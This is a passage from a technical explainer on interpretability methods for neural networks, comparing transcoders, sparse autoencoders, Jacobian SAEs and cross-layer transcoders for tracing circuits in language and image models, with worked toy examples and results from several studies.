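To build a circuit, researchers repeat the calculation backwards. In the toy example, the transcoder feature contributed 1.4. Multiplying its encoder vector, (−0.6, 0.8), by 0.7 gives (−0.42, 0.56), whose dot product with the MLP's input is also 1.4. If that input was the sum of a token's starting vector (−1.0, 0) and an attention head's output (−0.2, 1.6), then the token contributed 0.42 and the head 0.98. Dunefsky and colleagues extend each path backwards, keep only the paths with the largest contributions at each step, and merge them into a graph.

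They also calculate a feature's de-embedding to get a quick idea of what it responds to. This is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it detects mainly Polish surnames. A de-embedding covers only the direct effect of a token, so it is less informative for features that depend on context.

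The method takes the attention scores as given, so it can trace a name that a head copied from earlier in the sentence but can't explain why the head attended to that name. It also treats normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, as multiplication by a constant measured on the text being analysed. The graph needs a separate node for the transcoder's error, or the contributions will not add up to the true total.

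### Case studies on GPT-2 small

The first demonstrations date from 2024 and used GPT-2 small. In nine "blind" case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from the ninth layer and tried to work out what activates each one. They could look at activations, contributions and de-embeddings, but they could not read the input text and knew its tokens only by position. This rule was meant to keep them from looking only for circuits that fit examples they had already read.

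One feature was strongly active on the 37th token of a text. The largest contributions from that token came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. Through attention, the feature also received contributions from a feature for years such as 1973 one token back, a feature for surnames two tokens back, and a feature for opening brackets six tokens back. The researchers guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations. The text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature's other top examples also fitted the guess.

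They judged five of their nine guesses right, two mostly right and two wrong. One of the five correct guesses was that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. One wrong guess was that a feature was for biology as a subject of study, when it was also active on other sciences.

These results are quite good for guesses made without seeing the text. They show that connections between transcoder features can predict when a feature is active, but not that the transcoders compute the feature as the model does. Another feature, for "caught", illustrates the difference. Dunefsky and colleagues measured its activation in the original model and again after replacing every earlier MLP with a transcoder.

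| Text | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The original model distinguishes sharply between the two uses of the word, but replacing its MLPs with transcoders removed most of that distinction. The replacement also cut the citation feature's activation on a typical citation from about 12 to 5, even though the circuit had led to the right description.

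The other main case study used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 37. Earlier research had traced this behavior to one of the last MLPs in GPT-2 small and studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and found that the transcoder features that varied most were active for years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. The weights alone pointed to the same circuit. The strongest fixed connections to these features, through one attention head, came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, even though these numbers make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens.

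They then ranked the features and the neurons by how much they varied across the prompts, kept the top few of each and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years minus the total for the same or earlier years. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, sharply lowered the score, and removing it improved the score again.

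The circuit is easier to read because so few features can replace many neurons. But this result is weaker evidence about how the MLP works, because even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model, and the test doesn't show whether the harmful 24th feature reflects something the MLP does or a flaw in the transcoder.

### Circuits that keep SAEs

Another approach is to keep SAEs and accept links that hold only for the inputs tested. Marks and others took this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), keeping the SAE's reconstruction error fixed and using gradients to estimate how much each feature mattered on a given task.

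If such a circuit explains how the model does the task, most of its features should recur across examples, and removing them should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks, including two-digit addition, science exam questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They took the top 10% of units by estimated importance for each example, and defined the task's circuit as the units that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They compared three kinds of unit in Gemma-2-2B, one of which was features from Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs.

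| Unit | Average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | over 90% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were almost the same for every task, so they explain little about any one task. SAE features were specific to their tasks but varied a lot between examples. They were about as specific as neurons, but their circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

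The low consistency is less of a problem than it seems, because a model that adds 47 and 63 using features for those numbers should use different features for 12 and 35. In the Mary and John task, ablating the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A single list of features can't describe such a task, but a description in terms of variables (such as "the feature for the recipient's name") still might. Li and Subramani did not test transcoders, so it is unknown whether transcoder circuits have the same problem.

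Jacobian SAEs are also a pair of SAEs, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, but they are trained with a penalty that makes the links between their features sparse. These links are the entries of a Jacobian matrix, and each is a rate dz′/dz like the one at the start of this section. With about 32,000 features in each SAE, the matrix would have about a billion entries per token. Farnik and colleagues use TopK SAEs with 32 active features, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries are nonzero. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE.

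This approach has an advantage over transcoders because the links pass through the original MLP rather than a replacement that could compute the output differently. However, the calculation starts from the input SAE's reconstruction, so it ignores whatever that SAE missed. The penalty also directly rewards sparse links, so finding them afterwards is weak evidence that the MLP's computation is naturally sparse. A strong penalty worsens the reconstruction, mostly in the output SAE.

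Farnik and colleagues also checked whether the Jacobian predicts the effects of large changes. They subtracted 1 from the activation of an input feature, where the median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. This suggests that the Jacobian can predict the effects of ablations on a given text, but it doesn't mean that the links are the same across inputs. In the surname example, dz′/dp is 1 for every positive value of p in the novel, but 0 in the sports report when a Polish surname gives p an ordinary value.

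Farnik and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs on one MLP at a time, in models with at most 410 million parameters. They think no meaningful numerical comparison with transcoders is possible yet. A transcoder feature describes a computation inside the MLP, while a Jacobian SAE shows which input features an output feature depends on.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders for single layers can give long and repetitive circuits, because a model often strengthens the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven steps that were all features for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such paths with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and for every later one.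 The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

For the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes cross-layer transcoders trained on two models, with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced all of its MLPs at once, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of prompts.

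Ameisen and colleagues measured that figure only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excludes the easiest cases and isn't a rate for ordinary text. Replacing every MLP is also a much harder test than replacing one, because each layer's errors affect the inputs of the next. Still, the replacement model gave a different answer on half of these prompts, so a circuit found in it could easily differ from the one the original model uses.

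For this reason they build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They add the reconstruction error back at every layer and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

The attribution graph for a prompt describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Its edges are contributions calculated much as in the formula above, with the decoder vectors summed over the layers between the two features. A graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the less important parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so whatever passes through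 them stays unexplained. One score measures how much of the influence on the output runs through features rather than errors. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones.

Ameisen and colleagues also found a problem with the input-invariant part of the formula. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that are never active on the same text. The connection between two such features can be large but have no effect on the model's behavior. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game were to features with no clear relation to games.

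They reduced this interference by weighting each fixed connection V by how often the two features are active together:

V × E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

Here i is the earlier feature, j is the later one, and E is the average over a large body of text. A connection between features that are never active together gets a value of zero. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after this correction, but it also had the unintended effect of moving some connections with tiny original weights to the top. The correction makes data necessary again, because the fixed weights can show that English surnames would help activate a later feature, but not whether they ever do in real text.

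### Testing the graphs in the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in that model. In their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", one path works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95. If this is right, disrupting the last-digit path should change the last digit and leave the rest roughly intact. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

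This supports the claim of separate paths, since an intervention that only damaged the model would probably not have kept the tens digit. But ordinary text never produces negative feature activations, so the test has the same weakness as other strong steering experiments. In another case study, on acronyms, the researchers chose for each intervention the range of layers that lowered the correct answer's logit the most, which makes the effects look larger than a typical choice would.

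Their broader tests are less prone to selection bias. They used the graph to predict how strongly each feature would influence others, then ablated features in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and the measured effect on later features was 0.72. The graph's influence score also predicted a feature's effect on the output much better than the feature's activation did.

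So the graphs are a good guide to which features influence which others, but they predict the effects of a change less accurately. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew significantly with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. Larger dictionaries made the mismatch in size worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes this, since normalisation in the original model would rescale the residual stream after a change.

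These tests would miss some errors. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in both the graphs and the case-study interventions, so a feature that works by redirecting attention could look unimportant in both. The cross-layer design can also hide steps. With single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these steps. If the original model also takes them, the graph's shorter path is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism. Single-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the mechanism, as in Olah's toy model.

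Interventions can test the connections within a circuit as well as its endpoints. Hanna and Ameisen did this by freezing features in their study of planning in Qwen-3 models. Suppose a graph implies that a feature for the planned word "accountant" activates a feature for words that start with a vowel, which then makes the model write "an" instead of "a". Ablating the "accountant" feature should make "an" less likely. If that feature acts only through the vowel feature, as the graph implies, the same ablation should have no effect on "an" while the vowel feature is frozen at its original value. If "an" still becomes less likely, the "accountant" feature must also act by a route missing from the graph.

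## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders compared on the same models

Transcoders make it easier to trace circuits through an MLP, but this would be a bad trade-off if their features were harder to interpret than an SAE's or reproduced the model less accurately. Several groups have compared the two by training both on the same model. Transcoder features were at least as interpretable as SAE features, but the results on accuracy conflict.

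### What makes a comparison fair

A sparse autoencoder and a transcoder should be trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same text and the same number of features. They should also have the same L0. Giving both the same sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee this, so researchers usually train several of each with different penalties, plot the error or substitution loss against L0 and compare the curves.

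The comparison also depends on where the SAE is placed. An SAE on the MLP's input reads the same vector as the transcoder, so it is good for comparing what the features respond to, but it reconstructs a different vector, so the errors aren't comparable. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same target as the transcoder, so both the errors and the substitution losses are comparable.

An SAE on the residual stream tends to have a higher substitution loss than a transcoder because it replaces much more of the model. If an MLP's output has a hundredth of the residual stream's variance, then at the same relative error, the SAE's squared error is a hundred times the transcoder's.

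A transcoder can sometimes reconstruct an MLP's output better than an SAE on that output, even though the SAE reads the vector it has to produce. The toy SAE from the first section failed on the activation (1.4, 0.8) because the overlap between features A and B hid B. If that activation is an MLP's output and the MLP's input is (2, 1), with A and B along the two axes, a transcoder can read both strengths without interference and produce (1.4, 0.8) exactly.

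The SAE has the advantage when the MLP computes something that is awkward to build from ReLUs. Suppose an MLP multiplies two numbers, g and u, each of which is 1 or 2, and writes the product along one direction. An SAE needs one feature for that direction. A transcoder can get the same products from

ReLU(g + u − 1) + ReLU(g + u − 3)

but this takes two features, and both are active when g and u are 2. So which method does better depends on the MLP.

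### Conflicting results from 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues made the first detailed comparison in 2024, on models that were small even then. To compare interpretability, they took 50 random features from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input. They shuffled the features and judged whether the texts that most activated each one shared a pattern, without knowing which dictionary the feature came from.

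| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| of which seemed to respond to a single token, whatever the context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three interpretable features out of 50 could easily be chance. The difference in single-token features is more striking. A plausible reason is that the MLP's input contains the current token's own vector, which the SAE has to reproduce whether or not the MLP uses it. The transcoder needs only the information that helps predict the MLP's output. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, and features that appear to respond to a single token in their top examples may behave differently on other inputs.

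To compare accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues switched to SAEs on MLP outputs. They trained SAEs and transcoders with a range of sparsity penalties for GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and measured substitution loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs to save computing power. They acknowledge that the SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders with other settings.

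Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite later that year. They trained a set of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B alongside the Gemma Scope SAEs, and at equal L0 the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the SAEs on MLP outputs did. They offer four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may not suit larger or more modern models as well as SAEs do. Gemma 2, for instance, has gated MLPs, which multiply pairs of numbers computed from the input.
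- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two studies may contain an implementation error.
- Other differences in training may have favoured SAEs in Gemma Scope or held them back in the earlier study.

Size alone is not a convincing explanation, since the transcoders' advantage had grown with size up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gated MLPs are a better explanation, because they compute products like the one in the example above. I think training is at least as likely an explanation, because in each study the method that did better was the one the training settings had been chosen for. Dunefsky and colleagues used none of the usual methods for preventing dead features, which are never active and waste part of the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders with the recipe they had developed for SAEs and changed only two details.

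### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose made a more closely matched comparison in 2025. They trained SAEs and transcoders with TopK and used the MLP's output as the target for both. Transcoder features received higher automated interpretability scores than SAE features, and the researchers recommend transcoders over SAEs.

The advice applies to SAEs trained on MLP outputs, the kind used in the comparison. These SAEs differ from transcoders in both their input and their training objective, so either difference could explain their lower scores. In the blind ratings from 2024, where both dictionaries took the MLP's input, the overall gap was small. Adding an SAE trained on MLP inputs to the comparison would help separate the two explanations. High automated scores also need caution, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get them too.

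Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the input to the output:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and sparse features represent linear functions badly. Suppose an MLP halves its input. A plain transcoder can reproduce this exactly with two features per dimension, like the earlier dictionary of raw coordinates, but about half of them would be active on every token. A skip transcoder can set W_skip to half the identity matrix and use no features. It can represent the earlier counterexample, an MLP that only rotates its input, in the same way.

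Paulo and colleagues found that the skip connection improved fidelity without making the features less interpretable. They trained all three kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, but only SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2-2B. Their results therefore don't show whether plain transcoders do worse than SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

A comparison at equal L0 also slightly favors the skip transcoder, because L0 doesn't count what passes through W_skip. An SAE can't benefit from a skip connection in the same way, because it could then copy its input to its output without learning any features.

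In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released new dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, including transcoders with and without skip connections. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0 for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. It doesn't compare either version with SAEs, so it doesn't settle the conflict from 2024.

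McDougall and colleagues also found that skip connections made attribution graphs sparser. On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence on the output. Part of this follows from the design, because linear steps that would otherwise need features become part of the connections between features. With one MLP between an earlier feature and a later one, and ignoring normalisation, the earlier feature's contribution becomes

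z_i × (d_i · e′ + (W_skip d_i) · e′)

The second term is its effect through the skip connection. In the toy circuit, d_i · e′ was 0.7. If a second MLP in between has a skip matrix equal to half the identity, the factor becomes 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, which still depends only on the weights. Including this term could shorten repetitive circuits like the one for Copenhagen.

A good linear fit on ordinary text can still misrepresent the MLP. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(v) and v is never negative in the training text, a skip connection that passes v through unchanged matches the neuron perfectly on that text. But if an intervention makes v negative, the neuron outputs zero and the skip connection outputs a negative number.

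### Matched comparisons on an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared the two methods on FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps. In the part of the model they studied, the text prompt and the image each have their own residual stream and their own MLPs. They compared the methods in both streams at three layers, for a total of six comparisons. For each comparison, they trained three transcoders for the MLP and three SAEs on its output. The transcoders and SAEs had the same architecture, data and training procedure, and differed only in their objective.

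At matched L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar to or modestly lower than the SAEs' in all six cases. This is the cleanest of these comparisons on a model in practical use, though identical training may not suit both methods equally. For example, both kinds of dictionary started with each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector. This makes sense for an SAE but not for a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder vectors belong to different spaces. Lieberum and colleagues had dropped this initialization for their transcoders for that reason.

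The six comparisons measure only sparsity and reconstruction error, on a model that generates images. But transcoders also did better in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which used a model built to have known units. I think the evidence suggests that the two methods are about equally accurate, with Gemma Scope as the main exception. That is a good result for transcoders, since they predict the output without receiving it as input and also provide links between features.

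Mazur and colleagues tested whether those links help people choose features to change. FLUX tends to draw certain objects, such as stop signs, in their usual red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as white. They multiplied the activation of a feature for red image regions by −80, either alone or together with three features from the text stream, and compared four ways of choosing the three. Each method produced 240 images from eight prompts, and one person labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

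| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that stood out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph beat the next-best method by 5.4 points at producing the requested colour. This difference was not statistically significant, but the graph's features destroyed fewer objects. The graph's lead was larger on two other image models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where an AI model did the labelling.

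All the features in this experiment came from transcoders, so it compares ways of choosing features, not SAEs with transcoders. SAE users could apply any of the three activation-based methods. The experiment didn't test gradient-based attribution, which SAE users could also apply and which worked much better than correlation in the tests by Guo and colleagues. A multiplier of −80 takes features far outside their normal range, so the results are better evidence of how well the features can control the model than of how the model ordinarily uses them.

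### What the scores leave out

The interpretability and accuracy scores don't show whether the model uses an individual feature. The blind ratings depend only on when a feature is active, which its encoder determines. Shuffling the decoder vectors among the features would make the dictionary's output nonsense but leave the ratings unchanged.

Reconstruction error and substitution loss would reveal this, but a dictionary with features like "red square" could still do well on both. The scores also don't show whether either kind of dictionary improves on the MLP's own neurons.

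Researchers could compare the causal relevance of features more directly with an SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder for the same MLP, because both write to the same space. They could ablate features of similar strength from each, keep the reconstruction error in place and compare how well the features' descriptions predict what changes. That would still test effects on the output rather than the mechanism inside the MLP.

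### Choosing between transcoders and residual-stream SAEs

A transcoder is a better choice than an SAE for studying how an MLP computes something. An SAE on the MLP's output doesn't show how the MLP's input produces the output features, and it has no clear advantage in accuracy or interpretability.

The case for SAEs is stronger on the residual stream, because learning features that don't affect an MLP's output does little to reduce a transcoder's error. In the task about Mary and John, for example, attention heads carry the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and at least one MLP in GPT-2 small contributes almost nothing. A transcoder for that MLP could leave out the name without increasing its error. A residual-stream SAE at the same depth has to represent the name to reconstruct the activation well, and an edit to the residual stream at that point reaches every later layer.

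Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* similarly recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding features connected to a behaviour and for steering, and suggests a dictionary of about 262,000 features with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users. For circuit analysis, it recommends transcoders with skip connections on every layer, possibly with only 16,000 features each, because the computation needed to trace circuits grows quickly with model size.

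A residual-stream SAE needs only one layer, so it also takes less compute to start with. Someone who finds an important feature can then use transcoders at earlier layers to look for its causes, but the SAE and the transcoders may divide the same information into different features.

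## Tests on models whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a large language model uses, so researchers have to compare dictionaries using indirect measures such as reconstruction error. With an artificial model or artificial data, they know the true features in advance and can check whether a dictionary finds them.

The simplest version of this test uses artificial activations instead of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates them from a large set of known features, some of which tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that tests on language models are too noisy to separate better SAE designs from worse ones, and that most earlier artificial data were too small and unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on these activations and measured the cosine similarity between each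 true feature and the nearest learned one. They found that two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well while one is much closer to the true features. A TopK SAE with 20 active features explained 89.7% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.644, while a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active features explained 89.1% and had an average similarity of 0.489.

Testing whether a feature affects an output requires a model, because artificial activations have no later layers to process them. In some studies, researchers know the variables behind the text, such as each word's part of speech, and a model that has mastered the text must represent these somehow. In others, they know the model's own parts, because they chose its weights or gave it a structure in which each neuron is a separate unit. The models in both kinds of study are tiny, and their data are far simpler than ordinary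 writing. A method might do better or worse on a large model with more varied features.

### Features that follow the grammar without controlling it

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The first consists of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. The second, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before what it operates on. The third is a fragment of English with simple subject-verb-object sentences. The transformers each had two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99% of the strings they generated followed the rules.

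To write a valid Expr sequence, a model has to track how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1, and the sequence is complete when it reaches 0. A digit lowers the count by 1, an operator that takes one expression leaves it unchanged, and an operator that takes two raises it by 1. In "add, negate, 3, 5", the counts after each symbol are 2, 2, 1 and 0.

The researchers trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and found features that are close to ideal by the usual standards of interpretability. In the Expr model, one feature was active almost exactly when the count was 1, with a correlation of 0.972. In the English model, there were features for adjectives (0.985) and adverbs (0.999), among others.

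They then clamped individual features to test whether the features control the output. They replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, held one feature at a fixed value on every token, left the other features unchanged and ran the second layer on the result. The values ranged from the feature's highest observed strength to the negative of that strength, in case the feature worked in the opposite direction from what they expected.

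Changing the count feature did not affect how many expressions the Expr model wrote. If the model relied on this feature, holding it high should have made the model stop after one more expression. Four unfinished sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many whether the feature was held at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. Raising the adjective feature in the English grammar should have produced more nouns, since only a noun can follow an adjective there, but it did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences. Features for other parts of speech gave similar results.

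So a feature can correlate almost perfectly with a variable that the model must track and still not be causally relevant. But the best SAEs in the study preserved the model's behaviour well when their whole reconstruction replaced the activation, so the experiment doesn't show that the model ignores the information. The second layer must have been getting it from other features.

The English SAE is also an extreme case because it allowed 128 features to be active at once in a 128-dimensional space, for a language with only 60 words. Sparsity therefore did little to stop it from spreading one variable over many features. Cho and colleagues found on Gemma-2-2B that each feature has a smaller effect when more can be active at once. Such spreading explains the Expr result less well, because that SAE allowed only 16 active features. Menon and colleagues also claim that most SAE features have no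 causal effect, but they tested only a handful. In larger models, clamping and ablating features usually do change the output.

Their remedy was to add a term to the SAE's loss that rewards features with predictable effects:

L = L_reconstruction + α L_sparsity + β L_causal

L_causal = ‖g(m z₁ + (1 − m) z₂) − [m g(z₁) + (1 − m) g(z₂)]‖²

Here z₁ holds the feature activations on one token, and z₂ holds those on the token in the same sequence with the most similar activations. The function g turns feature activations into logits, using the SAE's decoder and the rest of the transformer, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. If the logit for "dog" is 1 with z₁ and 5 with z₂, the extra term is smallest when activations halfway between z₁ and z₂ give a logit of 3.

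With this term, clamping the adjective feature raised the share of nouns, as the grammar predicts, and clamping those for verbs and adverbs also had the expected effects. However, the sentences became much less grammatical as soon as the mix of words shifted noticeably.

The new loss also changed which features the SAE could find. It is zero whenever g is linear, so it favours features that act on the output through the most nearly linear route. In this model that route is the second layer's MLP, because attention involves more nonlinear steps. Menon and colleagues checked this by clamping an adjective feature to its maximum and passing on only the resulting change in either the MLP's output or the attention output. With the MLP change alone, the model's predictions almost matched those of the fully altered run, with a KL divergence of 0.0065, compared with 1.38 for the attention change alone.

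This would explain why the method worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. What can follow one of these is the same anywhere in a sentence, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, which the model needs attention to determine. On brackets and Expr, where the model has to keep count across the whole sequence, SAEs trained with the new loss had no interpretable features. Training SAEs to find features with causal effects can therefore succeed and still miss most of what the model does.

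### Recovering the neurons of a sparse language model

Menon and colleagues knew the grammar but not how their transformers represented it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina removed much of that uncertainty in *Sparse Transformer* by training a language model whose neurons can serve as the true features. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active ones on each token:

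MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each neuron has an input vector (a row of V_in) and an output vector (a column of V_out). The MLP's output is a sum of eight known output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

People can also understand the neurons. One responds to words for planning, another to the moral at the end of a story and another to loud noises. Their automated interpretability score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5.

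The model's predictions also depend on small groups of these neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of "eat" when all the others were set to zero. Removing those 11 cut the probability to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, the typical circuit needed 12 neurons. Not every circuit was necessary, however. In one, three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 91% of it, so other neurons must have supplied the same information.

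To compare the two kinds of dictionary, the researchers trained a transcoder on one of the middle MLPs and an SAE on the same MLP's output. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so both had room for exactly the true set. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar decoder vector in the dictionary and then averaged the cosine similarities over all neurons:

score = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, d_j)

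The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Random decoder vectors would score about 0.24, because with 8,192 of them in 256 dimensions, some would point partly in the right direction by chance. The transcoder did much better than the SAE but didn't recover the neurons exactly, since a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. The transcoder's encoder vectors matched the neurons' input vectors less well, at 0.564. Its relative reconstruction error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

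One objection is that the model's design favours transcoders. Its MLP applies ReLU and then TopK with eight active neurons out of 8,192, which is exactly what the transcoder does. A transcoder could therefore reach zero error by copying the MLP's weights.

The researchers answer that the design also suits the SAE, because every MLP output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed set, which is the assumption behind SAEs. They add that the transcoder has a harder task, since it isn't given the output it has to produce. To test the objection, they trained both dictionaries with other sparsity rules, so that the transcoder no longer had the same form as the MLP. One was Matryoshka, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

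| Sparsity rule | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE in every comparison, so its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the same form as the MLP. But these tests changed only the dictionaries. The language model's MLP was always a sparse ReLU layer, which a transcoder can imitate much more easily than an MLP that multiplies numbers together, so the model's form could still account for part of the transcoder's lead. The size of that lead also depends on the rule. With TopK and eight active features, the SAE's error was nearly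 four times the transcoder's, but with Matryoshka the transcoder's error was only about a third lower.

The reply about the SAE's assumptions is also weaker than it looks. An SAE could have the right decoder vectors and still fail to identify which are active, because 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions overlap. Suppose the eight active neurons all have strength 1, their output vectors point in random directions and the SAE's encoder vectors are the same as its decoder vectors. The largest dot product between the activation and an inactive neuron's vector would typically be about 0.67. A neuron active at 0.5 could then lose its place to an inactive one. The transcoder avoids this problem by reading the MLP's input, although this advantage might be smaller for an MLP whose units are harder to compute from the input.

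The study includes a model that could provide a harder test. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixes roughly 150 of the original neurons, so the smaller MLP has superposition, but its underlying features are known. Nobody has yet reported whether a transcoder trained on this MLP recovers the original 8,192 neurons better than an SAE does. If it does, the objection about the model's form would be much weaker.

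The scores also measure only whether a dictionary recovers the MLP's neurons, and they count every neuron equally, even those whose output later layers never use. The researchers didn't ablate or amplify the learned features to see what they do. The result is therefore good evidence that transcoders are better than SAEs at finding units of the computation that produced an activation.

### A repeated input and the Jacobian

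A transcoder can also learn a unit that the model doesn't have, even for a very simple MLP. Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

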